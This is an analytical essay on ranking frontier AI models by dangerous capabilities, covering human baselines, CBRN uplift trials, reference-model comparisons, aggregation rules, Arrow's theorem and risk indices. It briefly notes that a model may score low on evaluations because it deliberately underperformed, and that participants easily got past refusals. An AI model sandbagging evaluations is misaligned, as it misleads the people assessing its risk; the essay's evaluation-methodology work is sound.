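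Many published baselines are weaker than these. Wei, Paskov and colleagues found pervasive faults in their review, *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025). As summarised in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), researchers used small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different questions, and left out any estimate of uncertainty. Even the headline comparison on the VCT mixes question sets, since o3 answered every question and each virologist answered a tailored selection. The 94% figure avoids this problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's.

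Developers often use expert baselines to rule danger out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, explains the reasoning in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. If a novice with a model's help still does far worse than a PhD-level specialist at some necessary task, lack of skill is holding the novice back. This assumes that people well short of expert level can't do serious damage. But a model that outperforms experts isn't necessarily dangerous. One that beats virologists on the VCT may have removed only one of several obstacles, and SecureBio points out that the test covers standard techniques and doesn't measure how hazardous they are.

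### People working without AI

Comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't comes closer to measuring danger, because it shows what a model adds. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a standard measure of uplift in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*:

*U = performance with AI / performance without AI*

If *U* is 5, AI has multiplied performance by five. If nobody can do the task unaided, the denominator is zero and *U* is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This is a sensible warning, but it doesn't help rank models, because a model that raises novices from 0% to 2% ties with one that raises them from 0% to 90%. In a small trial, one lucky success in the control group could also turn an infinite uplift into a modest one.

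Vaccaro and colleagues also want every trial to test the model by itself. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a person used the model's help skilfully or just copied out its answer. Zhang and colleagues did test models alone, along with novices who had AI, novices who had only ordinary web search, and, on some tests, experts. Ten people from non-science backgrounds answered written questions, switching between the two conditions. Another 47, with science and programming backgrounds, mostly did one longer computer task each, either with AI or without. Overall, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5.)

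On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. On a related test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts scored 31.0%. Measured against unaided novices, AI made more difference on the VCT, multiplying scores by 5.4, compared with 4.0 on the pathogen test. Measured against experts, the assisted novices did better on the pathogen test, scoring 1.33 times as high as the experts, compared with 1.25 times on the VCT. There were only ten novices, so neither difference is reliable, but two reasonable baselines can rank the same results differently.

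The assisted novices often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test they scored 25.3%, against 32.5% for experts and 49.2% for the best model. An uplift score therefore partly measures how well the participants use AI, and it may understate what a practised user could do. It also reflects safeguards, because the participants used ordinary commercial models, although 89.6% of them gave no sign of difficulty getting past refusals. The participants could choose among several models, so the study can't show which one helped most.

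The control group's resources matter just as much. In one long virology task, everyone received the key scientific paper, and the group with AI did no better than the group without it (53.4% against 58.2%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper made the task a test of reading rather than of finding information, although refusals by some models and a mistake in the participants' instructions also affected the result. It is also getting harder to arrange a control group without any AI. The researchers had to tell people to use a view of Google that leaves out its AI summaries.

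Amazon ran one of the largest uplift studies, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 527 people to write attack plans in four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) using a pre-release Amazon model. Outside the nuclear domain, participants had taken at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject. The researchers excluded people with more training on the grounds that they could plan an attack without AI, so the results don't measure how much the model would help an expert.

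Participants in each domain fell into three groups. A control group planned with web search only, and a treatment group planned with the model from the start. A crossover group planned with web search on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. The researchers could therefore measure separately whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one. In at least one domain, both effects were statistically significant but in opposite directions.

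Sixty-seven specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. Each plan went to two technical experts and two experts in how terrorists or other violent groups operate, with extra graders when scores were far apart. They rated its accuracy, completeness and chances of success. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if some measure improved by at least 10% of its range and the improvement was statistically significant, both for new plans and for revised ones. Graders also judged whether the model's instruction matched that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. The model met this criterion in a domain if at least 10% of the assisted plans earned that rating.

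| Domain | Assisted plans rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | Not confirmed |
| Radiological | 68% | Confirmed |
| Nuclear | 26% | Not confirmed |
| Biological | 19% | Not confirmed |

The model met the expert-level criterion in all four domains, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological one. In chemistry, expert-level ratings were as common as in the radiological domain, yet access to the model made no confirmed difference. This may be because participants could find equally good chemical information through a search engine, but the researchers didn't test this.

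The study also compared the assisted plans with historical plots. Graders estimated the chance that each plan would lead to the actual use of a weapon, and the researchers compared the average estimates with the share of real plots that had got that far. The estimates were 23% for radiological plans, 11% for chemical ones and 7% for biological ones, while the historical rates were 7%, 55% and 26%. Chemical planning looks more dangerous than biological planning on the estimates alone, but less dangerous relative to history, because the chemical estimate is a fifth of its historical rate and the biological estimate is about a quarter of its own. The difference is small and the historical records are limited (the radiological rate comes from three plots out of 42), but absolute and relative scores give different orders on these real data.

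This is an order of domains, though, and all the results concern one model. To rank models, the researchers would have had to give another model to a comparable group, with the same tasks and the same graders. Their later retest can't be used to rank models either, because its result reflects safeguards as well as capability. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds after Amazon trained it against the radiological problem and updated its content filters.

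Gupta and colleagues guarded against finding uplift by chance. They required two kinds of improvement and used the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each result when researchers make many comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues argue for erring toward false alarms instead, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm, and they warn that the Bonferroni correction can hide real risks. They also want researchers who find no significant effect to test whether the effect is small enough to ignore. Amazon's groups had 35 to 49 people each, so its failure to confirm uplift in three domains is weak evidence that there was none.

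Trials like this take a lot of work. Amazon's researchers invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants, and their experts graded each of roughly 700 plans at least four times. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically and applying the results to representative models, since testing every release may not be feasible. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a large trial can take months, while models improve from week to week. They propose predicting a new model's uplift from its public benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier trials. This would take much less work, but until someone runs a new trial, ranking models by predicted uplift just means ranking them by a weighted sum of their benchmark scores.

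The problem with cheaper trials is noise. Gupta and colleagues list an uplift of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, from a 2025 Anthropic trial with eight to ten people per condition. Anterola and colleagues report 1.82 for the same model, and that difference is almost five times the gap between their figures for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Unless two models go through the same trial, a difference in their uplift may be due more to the participants than to the models.

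Results from on-screen tests may also fail to carry over to a laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people using only the internet, and it reports that novices with AI can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. But Gupta and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of 153 novices doing laboratory work (Hong and colleagues, 2026), in which AI produced no significant improvement on the main measure and only modest benefits at intermediate stages.

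### Other models

The easiest baseline to use is another model, because a developer only has to run the same tests on both models. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. A developer can use it to show that a new model's risk is acceptable if the model is broadly less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards, or about as capable as one that specific safeguards have made safe. In the second case, the developer has to apply similar safeguards to the new model.

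The argument is strongest when the new model is weaker than the reference model in every domain. If it is weaker in biology but stronger in cyber offence, the comparison is enough for biology, but cyber offence needs further testing. A relative assessment therefore separates models that are no more dangerous than the reference from models that need further testing, but it doesn't produce a complete ranking.

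Comparison with a reference model also depends on an earlier, more demanding judgement that the reference model was safe. If that judgement was wrong, the mistake carries over to every model that passes by comparison. The Forum's advice on small improvements relies on a threshold as well. A modest gain over the reference may be acceptable when both models are far from a dangerous level, but close to that level a small gain on a benchmark could mean meaningful progress towards it. The developer therefore needs at least a rough idea of where the threshold is.

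The comparison can go wrong in more ordinary ways. Developers may prompt the two models differently, or one model may have seen the test answers in training. A model may score low because it refused or deliberately underperformed. Developers also run the same benchmark on different infrastructure, which makes comparisons across companies less reliable than comparisons within one. And a model can gain an ability that the old tests don't cover. The Forum says a new modality that could help with laboratory work may warrant a thorough assessment even if the model scores below the frontier on general benchmarks.

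The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model for a particular systemic risk. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause that harm, and the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also know of no other difference between the models that would raise the risk. A model that qualifies can skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires for that risk. Because the comparison covers one risk at a time, the same model can qualify for biological weapons but not for cyber offence.

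Some developers also tie their duties to what competitors have released. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Meta's test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat also makes its obligations depend partly on its rivals, as do similar references that Williams and colleagues found in other companies' frameworks.

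Clauses like these are a poor basis for ranking models, even if they are sensible policy. If two companies released identical models a month apart, the first would add a great deal to what was already available and the second would add nothing.

### Fixed scales calibrated to people

Burden's objection that AI models don't form a stable population applies to any scale built from other models' scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which scores each model without reference to any other.

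ADeLe has 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning and comprehension, several kinds of knowledge, and sources of difficulty such as a question's length. A written guide for each scale describes what a question demands at levels 0 to 5 and above. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, and its ratings closely matched a consensus of five human annotators. To score a model on one scale, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher and plotted the model's success rate against the demand level *d*. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

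*probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))*

Here *k* sets how steeply success falls off, and *a* is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If someone padded the test with 500 copies of each of its hardest questions, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability score would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level wouldn't change. This is close to what Glaser meant by a continuum of proficiency. Unlike raw percentages and expert baselines, the ability score doesn't change with the mix of questions.

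The scales still lack a common unit. Level 4 in knowledge and level 4 in quantitative reasoning come from separate guides, so they may not be equally impressive. As a rule of thumb, the designers wanted each extra level to cut the share of people who could succeed by a factor of ten. Romero and colleagues set out to check this against human data. They compare a common unit to horsepower, which can measure both a mill and a light bulb.

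They collected questions with known human success rates from international school tests, public intelligence tests and other sources. None of the people who took those tests represent humanity as a whole, so the researchers asked language models to convert each success rate into an estimate for the entire world population, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. If a share *p* of the world could answer a question, its difficulty is

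*L = −log_B(p)*

where *B* is the factor by which success falls from one level to the next. With *B* = 10, level 3 is what one person in a thousand can manage. Romero and colleagues then worked out the value of *B* that best fitted each scale. It came to about 5.1 for knowledge, 1.7 for quantitative reasoning and 1.6 for comprehension, and about 32 for the sheer volume of a task.

On these figures, about one person in 670 reaches level 4 in knowledge, but one in nine reaches level 4 in quantitative reasoning. Calibration can therefore change which of a model's abilities looks stronger. A model at level 3 in knowledge and level 5 in quantitative reasoning looks better at reasoning on the original scales. After calibration, its knowledge looks stronger, because about one person in 130 reaches its level in knowledge and one in 16 reaches its level in reasoning. Romero and colleagues conclude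 that current AI systems are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

The conclusion depends on the language models' estimates, which vary in accuracy. Romero and colleagues tested the method by giving language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asking for the rate of the full sample, which the researchers already knew. On one set of intelligence tests, the estimates were off by only three to four percentage points on average. On an international mathematics and science test, they correlated with the true rates at only 0.5 to 0.7, whereas the subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83. The estimates tracked the results moderately well for the United States, England and similar countries, and hardly at all for a group that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt. Extrapolating from a test's sample to the whole world is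 a larger step, and there is no worldwide result to check it against. Some scales also fit badly. On the scale for reasoning about other people's minds, higher levels came out as easier, probably because there were too few hard questions.

The world population is also an odd baseline for measuring danger. It includes babies and people with dementia, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge, so it is easier to beat than a baseline of educated, healthy adults. One person in 670 is still about 12 million people worldwide, far more than the number of trained virologists. A model could therefore be well above this baseline in biological knowledge without giving a competent attacker any new information.

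None of the 18 scales measures a dangerous capability, although Zhou and colleagues say that others could extend the method to traits that affect safety. With suitable guides for virology and hacking, an evaluator might report that a model can do what one person in a million can do in one domain and what one in a thousand can do in the other. Rarity would then be a common unit for both domains, but it would not measure danger, because many rare skills are harmless.

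## Combining domains into one ranking

Baselines start to affect how systems rank when an evaluator combines several domains into one score. The method of combining them, called an aggregation rule, can be a mean, a maximum, a count of thresholds crossed or something more elaborate. An example with three invented systems shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of rule. Each system has taken one test in biology and one in cyber offence, and human experts have taken both.

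| | Biology | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 44% | 60% |
| System B | 30% | 84% |
| System C | 40% | 70% |
| Human experts | 22% | 80% |

A is the strongest in biology and B in cyber offence, while C comes second in both. No system beats another in both domains, so the overall order depends entirely on the aggregation rule. Here are the results of five rules that an evaluator might reasonably use:

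| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of raw scores | 52 | 57 | 55 | B, C, A |
| Mean of ratios to experts' scores | 1.375 | 1.207 | 1.347 | A, C, B |
| Geometric mean of raw scores | 51.4 | 50.2 | 52.9 | C, A, B |
| Number of expert baselines exceeded | 1 | 2 | 1 | B, then A and C tied |
| Number of domains with a score of at least 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | All tied |

### What a baseline can change

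Within a single domain, subtracting the same baseline from every score, or dividing by it, can't reorder the systems. The same goes for a common method with two references, such as the scores of novices and experts:

*rescaled score = (score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)*

A system that matches the novices gets a rescaled score of 0, and one that matches the experts gets 1. If two systems score *x* and *y*, their rescaled scores differ by *(x − y) / (upper reference − lower reference)*. The denominator is positive and the same for both systems, so rescaling doesn't change their order.

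The first of two exceptions is clipping, or cutting off scores above some maximum. Suppose an evaluator divides by the experts' scores but counts anything above expert level as 1. All three systems then tie in biology, so their ranking depends only on cyber offence. B averages 1, C about 0.94 and A about 0.88, which is the reverse of the order without clipping.

The other exception arises when systems have different baselines. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) describes a case from computer design. Some researchers divide a design's speed when running several programs at once by its speed when running one. A faster design can then get a lower score, because being fast on one program raises its baseline. Uplift trials have a similar weakness if each AI model has its own control group.

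The ranking across domains depends on whether the evaluator subtracts the baselines or divides by them. Subtracting doesn't change the order of the systems' mean scores, because it lowers every mean by the same amount, the mean baseline of 51. On average, A is 1 point above the experts, B is 6 above and C is 4 above, the same order as the raw means.

Dividing changes the weights of the domains. The mean ratio in the example is

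*½ × (biology score / 22 + cyber score / 80)*

so one point in biology counts as much as 80/22, or about 3.6, points in cyber offence. That is how A moves from last place to first. With two references, each domain's weight is 1 divided by the gap between the upper and lower references. A domain where experts barely outperform novices therefore gets a large weight, because each point covers more of the gap.

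This is an odd way to decide how much biology should count, because experts might score low either because the work is hard or because the marking is strict. Suppose the biology test in the example uses the all-or-nothing marking of the Virology Capabilities Test, with five statements per question and independent errors. If the evaluator marks each statement separately instead, the experts get about 74%, A 85%, B 79% and C 83%. The mean ratios become 0.95 for A, 1.06 for B and 1.00 for C, so the order changes from A, C, B to B, C, A even though all the answers are the same.

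### The geometric mean

Computer engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they compared machines by dividing each machine's results by those of a reference machine. In *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace argued that arithmetic means of such ratios lead to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean. For two scores, this is the square root of their product, and for *n* scores, it is the *n*th root of their product.

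The geometric mean solves the problem because the baselines factor out. If a system scores *x₁* and *x₂* in domains with baselines *b₁* and *b₂*, then

*√((x₁/b₁) × (x₂/b₂)) = √(x₁ × x₂) / √(b₁ × b₂)*

The denominator on the right is the same for every system, so it can't affect their order. In the example it is about 42, which turns the geometric means of 51.4, 50.2 and 52.9 into 1.22, 1.20 and 1.26. The order is C, A, B either way, and any other positive baselines would leave it unchanged. *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026), a paper on predicting the timing of events, shows the same thing by dividing one model's geometric mean by another's, so the reference model cancels out.

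So if one evaluator uses raw scores and another divides by expert baselines, they will agree on the order as long as both use the geometric mean. The two-reference formula can change the order because it also subtracts a lower reference. If novices score 5% in biology and 20% in cyber offence, the geometric means of the systems' leads over them are 39.5 for A, 40.0 for B and 41.8 for C, which moves B ahead of A.

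The order also depends on whether the evaluator records successes or failures. A fails 56% of the biology test and 40% of the cyber test, B fails 70% and 16%, and C fails 60% and 30%. The geometric means of these failure rates are 47.3% for A, 33.5% for B and 42.4% for C. Fewer failures mean more capability, so B now comes first and A last.

### Adding up harm

In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, a 1988 reply to Fleming and Wallace, the computer architect James Smith objected that the geometric mean may be consistent but is "consistently wrong". He argued that a summary should be proportional to what people care about, which for computers is the total time a set of programs takes. The article compares three computers on two programs that each need 100 million operations.

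| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Time for program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total time (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean speed (million operations a second) | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The arithmetic mean makes Computer 1 look about ten times as fast as the others, although it takes by far the longest to finish both programs. The geometric mean ties it with Computer 2, which finishes them nine times as fast. Only the harmonic mean (the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals) agrees with the total time. Smith advises working out the total before comparing it with a reference machine.

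For dangerous capabilities, the closest equivalent of total time is expected harm. Harms from separate domains add up, since a country that suffers a cyberattack and an epidemic suffers both. If each point on a test adds a fixed amount of expected harm, *v*, the total for a system is

*expected harm = v(biology) × biology score + v(cyber) × cyber score*

The weights in this arithmetic sum come from estimates of harm, and the sum doesn't include the experts' scores. B ranks first if a point in biology adds as much harm as a point in cyber offence, but A ranks first if a point in biology adds ten times as much.

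Nobody knows these weights. Anterola and colleagues tried to measure harm in a common unit and produced a figure for cyber offence, but none for biology or AI research. Harm is also unlikely to rise evenly with test scores. An increase from 40% to 44% might make no difference unless it lets the system help with the one stage that was holding attackers back. An evaluator who follows Smith would therefore have to convert each domain's score into expected harm before adding them, and the conversion might not be linear.

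Multiplication makes sense within a single attack, as in Anterola and colleagues' six-stage model of a biological attack. Ranking systems by the geometric mean of the six chances of success gives the right order, and a zero at one stage means the attack fails. Multiplication doesn't suit separate domains, because a system that scores zero in biology can still carry out a cyberattack on a bank.

Nematallah objects that Smith's rule assumes someone runs the programs one after another and waits for the total. In many test suites, the length of a program says nothing about its importance. On one server, the first of two programs in a standard suite takes 503 seconds and the second takes 113, but that doesn't make the first 4.5 times as important. Nematallah recommends choosing the mean by asking what the evaluator ultimately cares about:

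- If relative changes in that quantity matter most, use the geometric mean.
- If absolute changes matter most and the quantity rises in proportion to the measurement, use the arithmetic mean.
- If absolute changes matter most and the quantity is inversely proportional to the measurement, use the harmonic mean.

The last case could arise if a suite reports the cost of each successful attack, because a fixed budget buys fewer attacks as the cost rises. The arithmetic and harmonic means may also need weights if the link between measurement and quantity differs across tests.

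Nematallah's argument gives some support to the geometric mean when an evaluator has no estimates of harm, because percentages on two different tests are no more comparable than the running times of two programs. But the geometric mean isn't neutral either. It counts a rise from 1% to 2% in biology as equal to a rise from 40% to 80% in cyber offence, and it's hard to see why those should be equally dangerous. Where credible estimates of harm exist, Smith's approach is better because it adds up harm, which is what matters.

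### How a mean hides a dangerous ability

Designers of other benchmarks sometimes choose the geometric mean because it penalises imbalance. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that make long videos, illustrates this with two sets of scores, (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0.75, 0.05). Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.6 and 0.335. Penalising imbalance makes sense for videos, since one that fails badly on any requirement is probably a bad video.

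The geometric mean penalises a very low score in one domain, which is the opposite of what a danger ranking should do. If the three numbers were scores in biology, cyber offence and AI research, the second system would have a perfect score in biology. The geometric mean would still rank it far below the first system, even though its weakness at AI research wouldn't protect anyone from a pathogen.

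The problem is worst when a score is zero, because the geometric mean is then zero whatever the other scores are. Evaluators often avoid this by replacing zeros with a small positive number. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, sets the floor at 10⁻⁹. A floor that small barely changes positive scores, but the choice of floor can decide where a system with a zero ranks. With a floor of 10⁻⁹, a system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has a geometric mean of about 0.0009, far below that of a system scoring 0.1 in all three domains. With a floor of 0.01, its geometric mean is about 0.20, twice the other system's. Zeros are common on new and difficult tests, so this could easily happen.

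An arithmetic mean can hide a dangerous ability too, especially in a suite with many domains. Suppose a system scores 20% in each of ten domains, and its developer raises its biology score to 100%. Its arithmetic mean rises to only 28%, and its geometric mean to about 23.5%. Under both rules, a system that scores 30% in every domain still ranks higher.

An evaluator can avoid this by ranking each system by its strongest domain. But that requires scores that are comparable across domains, and the ranking again depends on the scale. The three systems in the example rank B, C, A by highest raw score, but A, C, B by highest ratio to experts.

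Counting thresholds has the same weakness. The last two rows of the table of five rules both use this method and differ only in their cut-offs. B comes first when the cut-offs are the experts' scores of 22% and 80%, but all three systems tie when the cut-off is 50% in both domains. Under either set of cut-offs, A gets no credit for scoring twice as high as the experts in biology.

The choice of mean may make little difference on real data. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks* (2026) ranks AI models by the energy they use on seven benchmarks. Rankings by total energy and by geometric mean were almost identical, with rank correlations between 0.985 and 0.995, where 1 means the same order. This example covers only energy, and some models may use more of it on every benchmark, which would make the two rankings agree.

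Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, report a much larger effect. They recalculated the leaderboards of several language-understanding benchmarks using geometric and harmonic means. Humans moved from third place to first on SuperGLUE, ahead of the models DeBERTa and T5+Meena, and from 16th to first on GLUE. The order of the models stayed the same on two multilingual benchmarks, XTREME and XGLUE.

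The change in the SuperGLUE ranking, however, came from adding two tests rather than from switching means. The leaderboard's arithmetic means cover eight tasks, while Shavrina and Malykh's geometric means also include two diagnostic tests. An arithmetic mean of all ten already puts humans first, with 89.4 against 88.3 for DeBERTa. On the original eight tasks, the geometric mean still puts DeBERTa first, with 89.9 against 89.1 for humans. The same kind of change may explain the jump on GLUE. For danger rankings, the choice of domains could likewise matter more than the choice of mean.

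### When a new system reverses the order of two others

Under every rule so far, the order of two systems depends only on their own scores and some fixed reference numbers. If the reference numbers instead come from the systems being ranked, adding a system can cause a rank reversal, in which two existing systems swap places even though their scores haven't changed.

Suppose the evaluator uses the two-reference formula, with the lowest-scoring system in each domain as the lower reference and the highest-scoring system as the upper one. A gets 1 in biology and 0 in cyber offence, B gets 0 and 1, and C gets 0.71 and 0.42. C has the highest average, 0.57, and A and B tie at 0.50.

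A fourth system, D, is then added, with scores of 10% in biology and 65% in cyber offence. This widens the biology range from 30–44% to 10–44%, so each percentage point in biology counts for less, and B's rescaled biology score rises from 0 to 0.59. The new averages are 0.79 for B, 0.65 for C, 0.50 for A and 0.10 for D, so adding a system that ranks last has moved B above C.

Average-rank rules have a similar problem. The evaluator ranks the systems within each domain and averages their places, so a new system's scores can determine which of two existing systems looks more dangerous. Before D arrives, A, B and C all have an average place of 2. Adding D pushes A down to fourth in cyber offence, so A's average becomes 2.5 while B's stays at 2, which puts B above A. If D had instead scored 35% in biology and 50% in cyber offence, it would have pushed B down in biology, and A would have ranked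 above B.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found many such reversals in published results. They used data from HELM, a project that runs language models on standard tests, including 57 subjects from the exam-style benchmark MMLU. For each subject, they ranked models by accuracy, running time and length of output, then averaged each model's three ranks. In high-school world history, they started with the 15 most accurate models that had complete data. Claude 3 Opus was third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth.

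The researchers then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 other models. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus lost a place on running time and GPT-3.5 didn't. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth overall, behind both Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

That figure isn't an estimate of how often danger rankings would change, because higher accuracy often means lower speed, whereas a model that is good at biology may well be good at hacking too. But the same mechanism affects any ranking that scores models by their average place or by the share of other models they beat, though not rankings with fixed human baselines.

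### Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority voting ranks one system above another if it is ahead in more domains, so adding a third system doesn't change how the first two compare. But majority votes can form a cycle. In formal logic, another MMLU subject, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length, so no model ranked first. Gordienko and colleagues searched groups of three metrics and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

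In the invented example, majority voting across the two domains leaves all three systems tied. The ranking in biology is A, C, B and the ranking in cyber offence is the reverse, so each system in a pair wins one domain. If the evaluator added a test of AI research, that test alone would determine the whole ranking.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can avoid all such problems. The theorem applies to three or more options and two or more voters. In a danger ranking, the options are systems and the voters are domains. Arrow showed that no rule that uses only the order within each domain can meet all of these conditions:

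- The rule works for every possible combination of domain rankings.
- It always gives a complete ranking without cycles.
- If one system is ahead of another in every domain, it is ahead overall.
- The order of two systems depends only on how each domain orders those two.
- No single domain always determines the overall order, regardless of the others.

Average-rank rules fail the fourth condition and majority voting fails the second. An evaluator who uses only the domain rankings, and makes no assumptions about which rankings can occur, has to give up at least one condition.

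Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a sensible danger ranking, because it assumes that the evaluator knows only the order in each domain, and test scores also show how far apart the systems are. A mean of raw scores uses that extra information. It always gives a complete ranking, possibly with ties, and a system that leads in every domain comes out ahead. The order of A and B depends only on their own scores, and neither domain alone determines the result. The evaluator still has to decide how many points in cyber offence are worth one point in biology, and the theorem doesn't help with that choice. Another option is to accept an incomplete ranking and order two systems only when one leads the other in every domain. In the example, that would leave all three systems unranked.

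The first condition may also be stronger than necessary. Gordienko and colleagues point out that a benchmark doesn't produce every conceivable combination of rankings, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. They identify three patterns under which majority voting meets the other four conditions. The first two patterns also require an odd number of metrics, at least three.

Under the first pattern, called single-peakedness, the models can be arranged along a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric has one best point and models do worse on that metric the further they are from it in either direction. Under the second, group separability, any set of models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other, though which group ranks higher may depend on the metric. Under the third, any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently.

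The researchers checked how often these patterns occur, using combinations of models and metrics from HELM. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of 198,702 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. It always did so with three accuracy metrics, but only in 80.84% of cases with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. By analogy, cycles should be rare in danger rankings if general ability drives the scores in every domain, and more common if developers build specialised models for biology or cyber offence. The researchers didn't test either possibility.

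If there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other one, even if the rest can't be ordered. If no model does, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. A regulator deciding which systems to inspect first might find this shortlist good enough.

### Two working indices

Two existing indices combine capability with something else, so neither is purely a ranking of dangerous capabilities. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and helped write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, runs one of them, a platform that monitors models from 15 leading developers. RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced the other, the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools.

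Concordia AI's platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control over AI. In each domain, a model gets a capability score and a safety score, the latter from tests of its behaviour, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. The risk index combines the two, so a highly capable model can have a low index if it has strong safeguards. In the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four domains, although the most capable models overall were mostly proprietary. The ranking is therefore closer to a ranking of residual risk than of inherent risk. It also partly reflects propensity, since Concordia AI treats a model's dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control.

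The platform also identifies a "risk Pareto frontier", which consists of every model for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 90 for safety, model B scores 60 and 40, and model C scores 50 and 60. A and B are on the frontier, but C isn't, because B is both more capable and less safe.

The frontier doesn't require anyone to decide how much safety makes up for a given amount of capability, but it can't show which of the first two models is more dangerous. An index ranks them, but the order depends on how much weight it gives to safety. The second model would rank higher if an evaluator subtracted the whole safety score from the capability score, but the first would if the evaluator subtracted only a tenth of it. In the 2025 report, most models on the frontier were reasoning models, which work through a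 problem at length before answering. They scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

Over the year before the report, the highest risk index rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. These percentages don't show which danger grew most in expected harm.

Combining tests within a domain raises the same questions as combining domains. In cyber offence, the best score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 on a knowledge test, from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 25 to 40 on Cybench's hacking puzzles. In a plain mean of the three, the exploitation test would account for about half of the rise and Cybench for about a fifth. But the ratios of new to old scores on these two tests are almost equal, at 1.66 and 1.60.

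*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) covers specialised tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins, rather than general-purpose models. The researchers divided the field into eight categories, including protein engineering and predicting the properties of pathogens. They found 1,131 tools, 890 by searching the literature, 196 by asking experts and 45 through targeted searches. They picked 367 with potentially frontier capabilities and narrowed these to 57. They chose the 57 partly for variety in tasks, types of tool and misuse-relevant capabilities, so the results don't show what proportion of all biological tools is dangerous.

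The researchers gave each of the 57 tools a composite score that combined its misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability. A test of capability alone doesn't measure maturity or availability. Under the composite score, a powerful tool that only its developers can use may rank below a weaker one that anyone can download. As with capability and safety, the method of combining the parts matters. Adding them can give a harmless tool a fairly high score just because it is popular and easy to obtain, whereas multiplying them gives any tool with no dangerous capability a score of zero.

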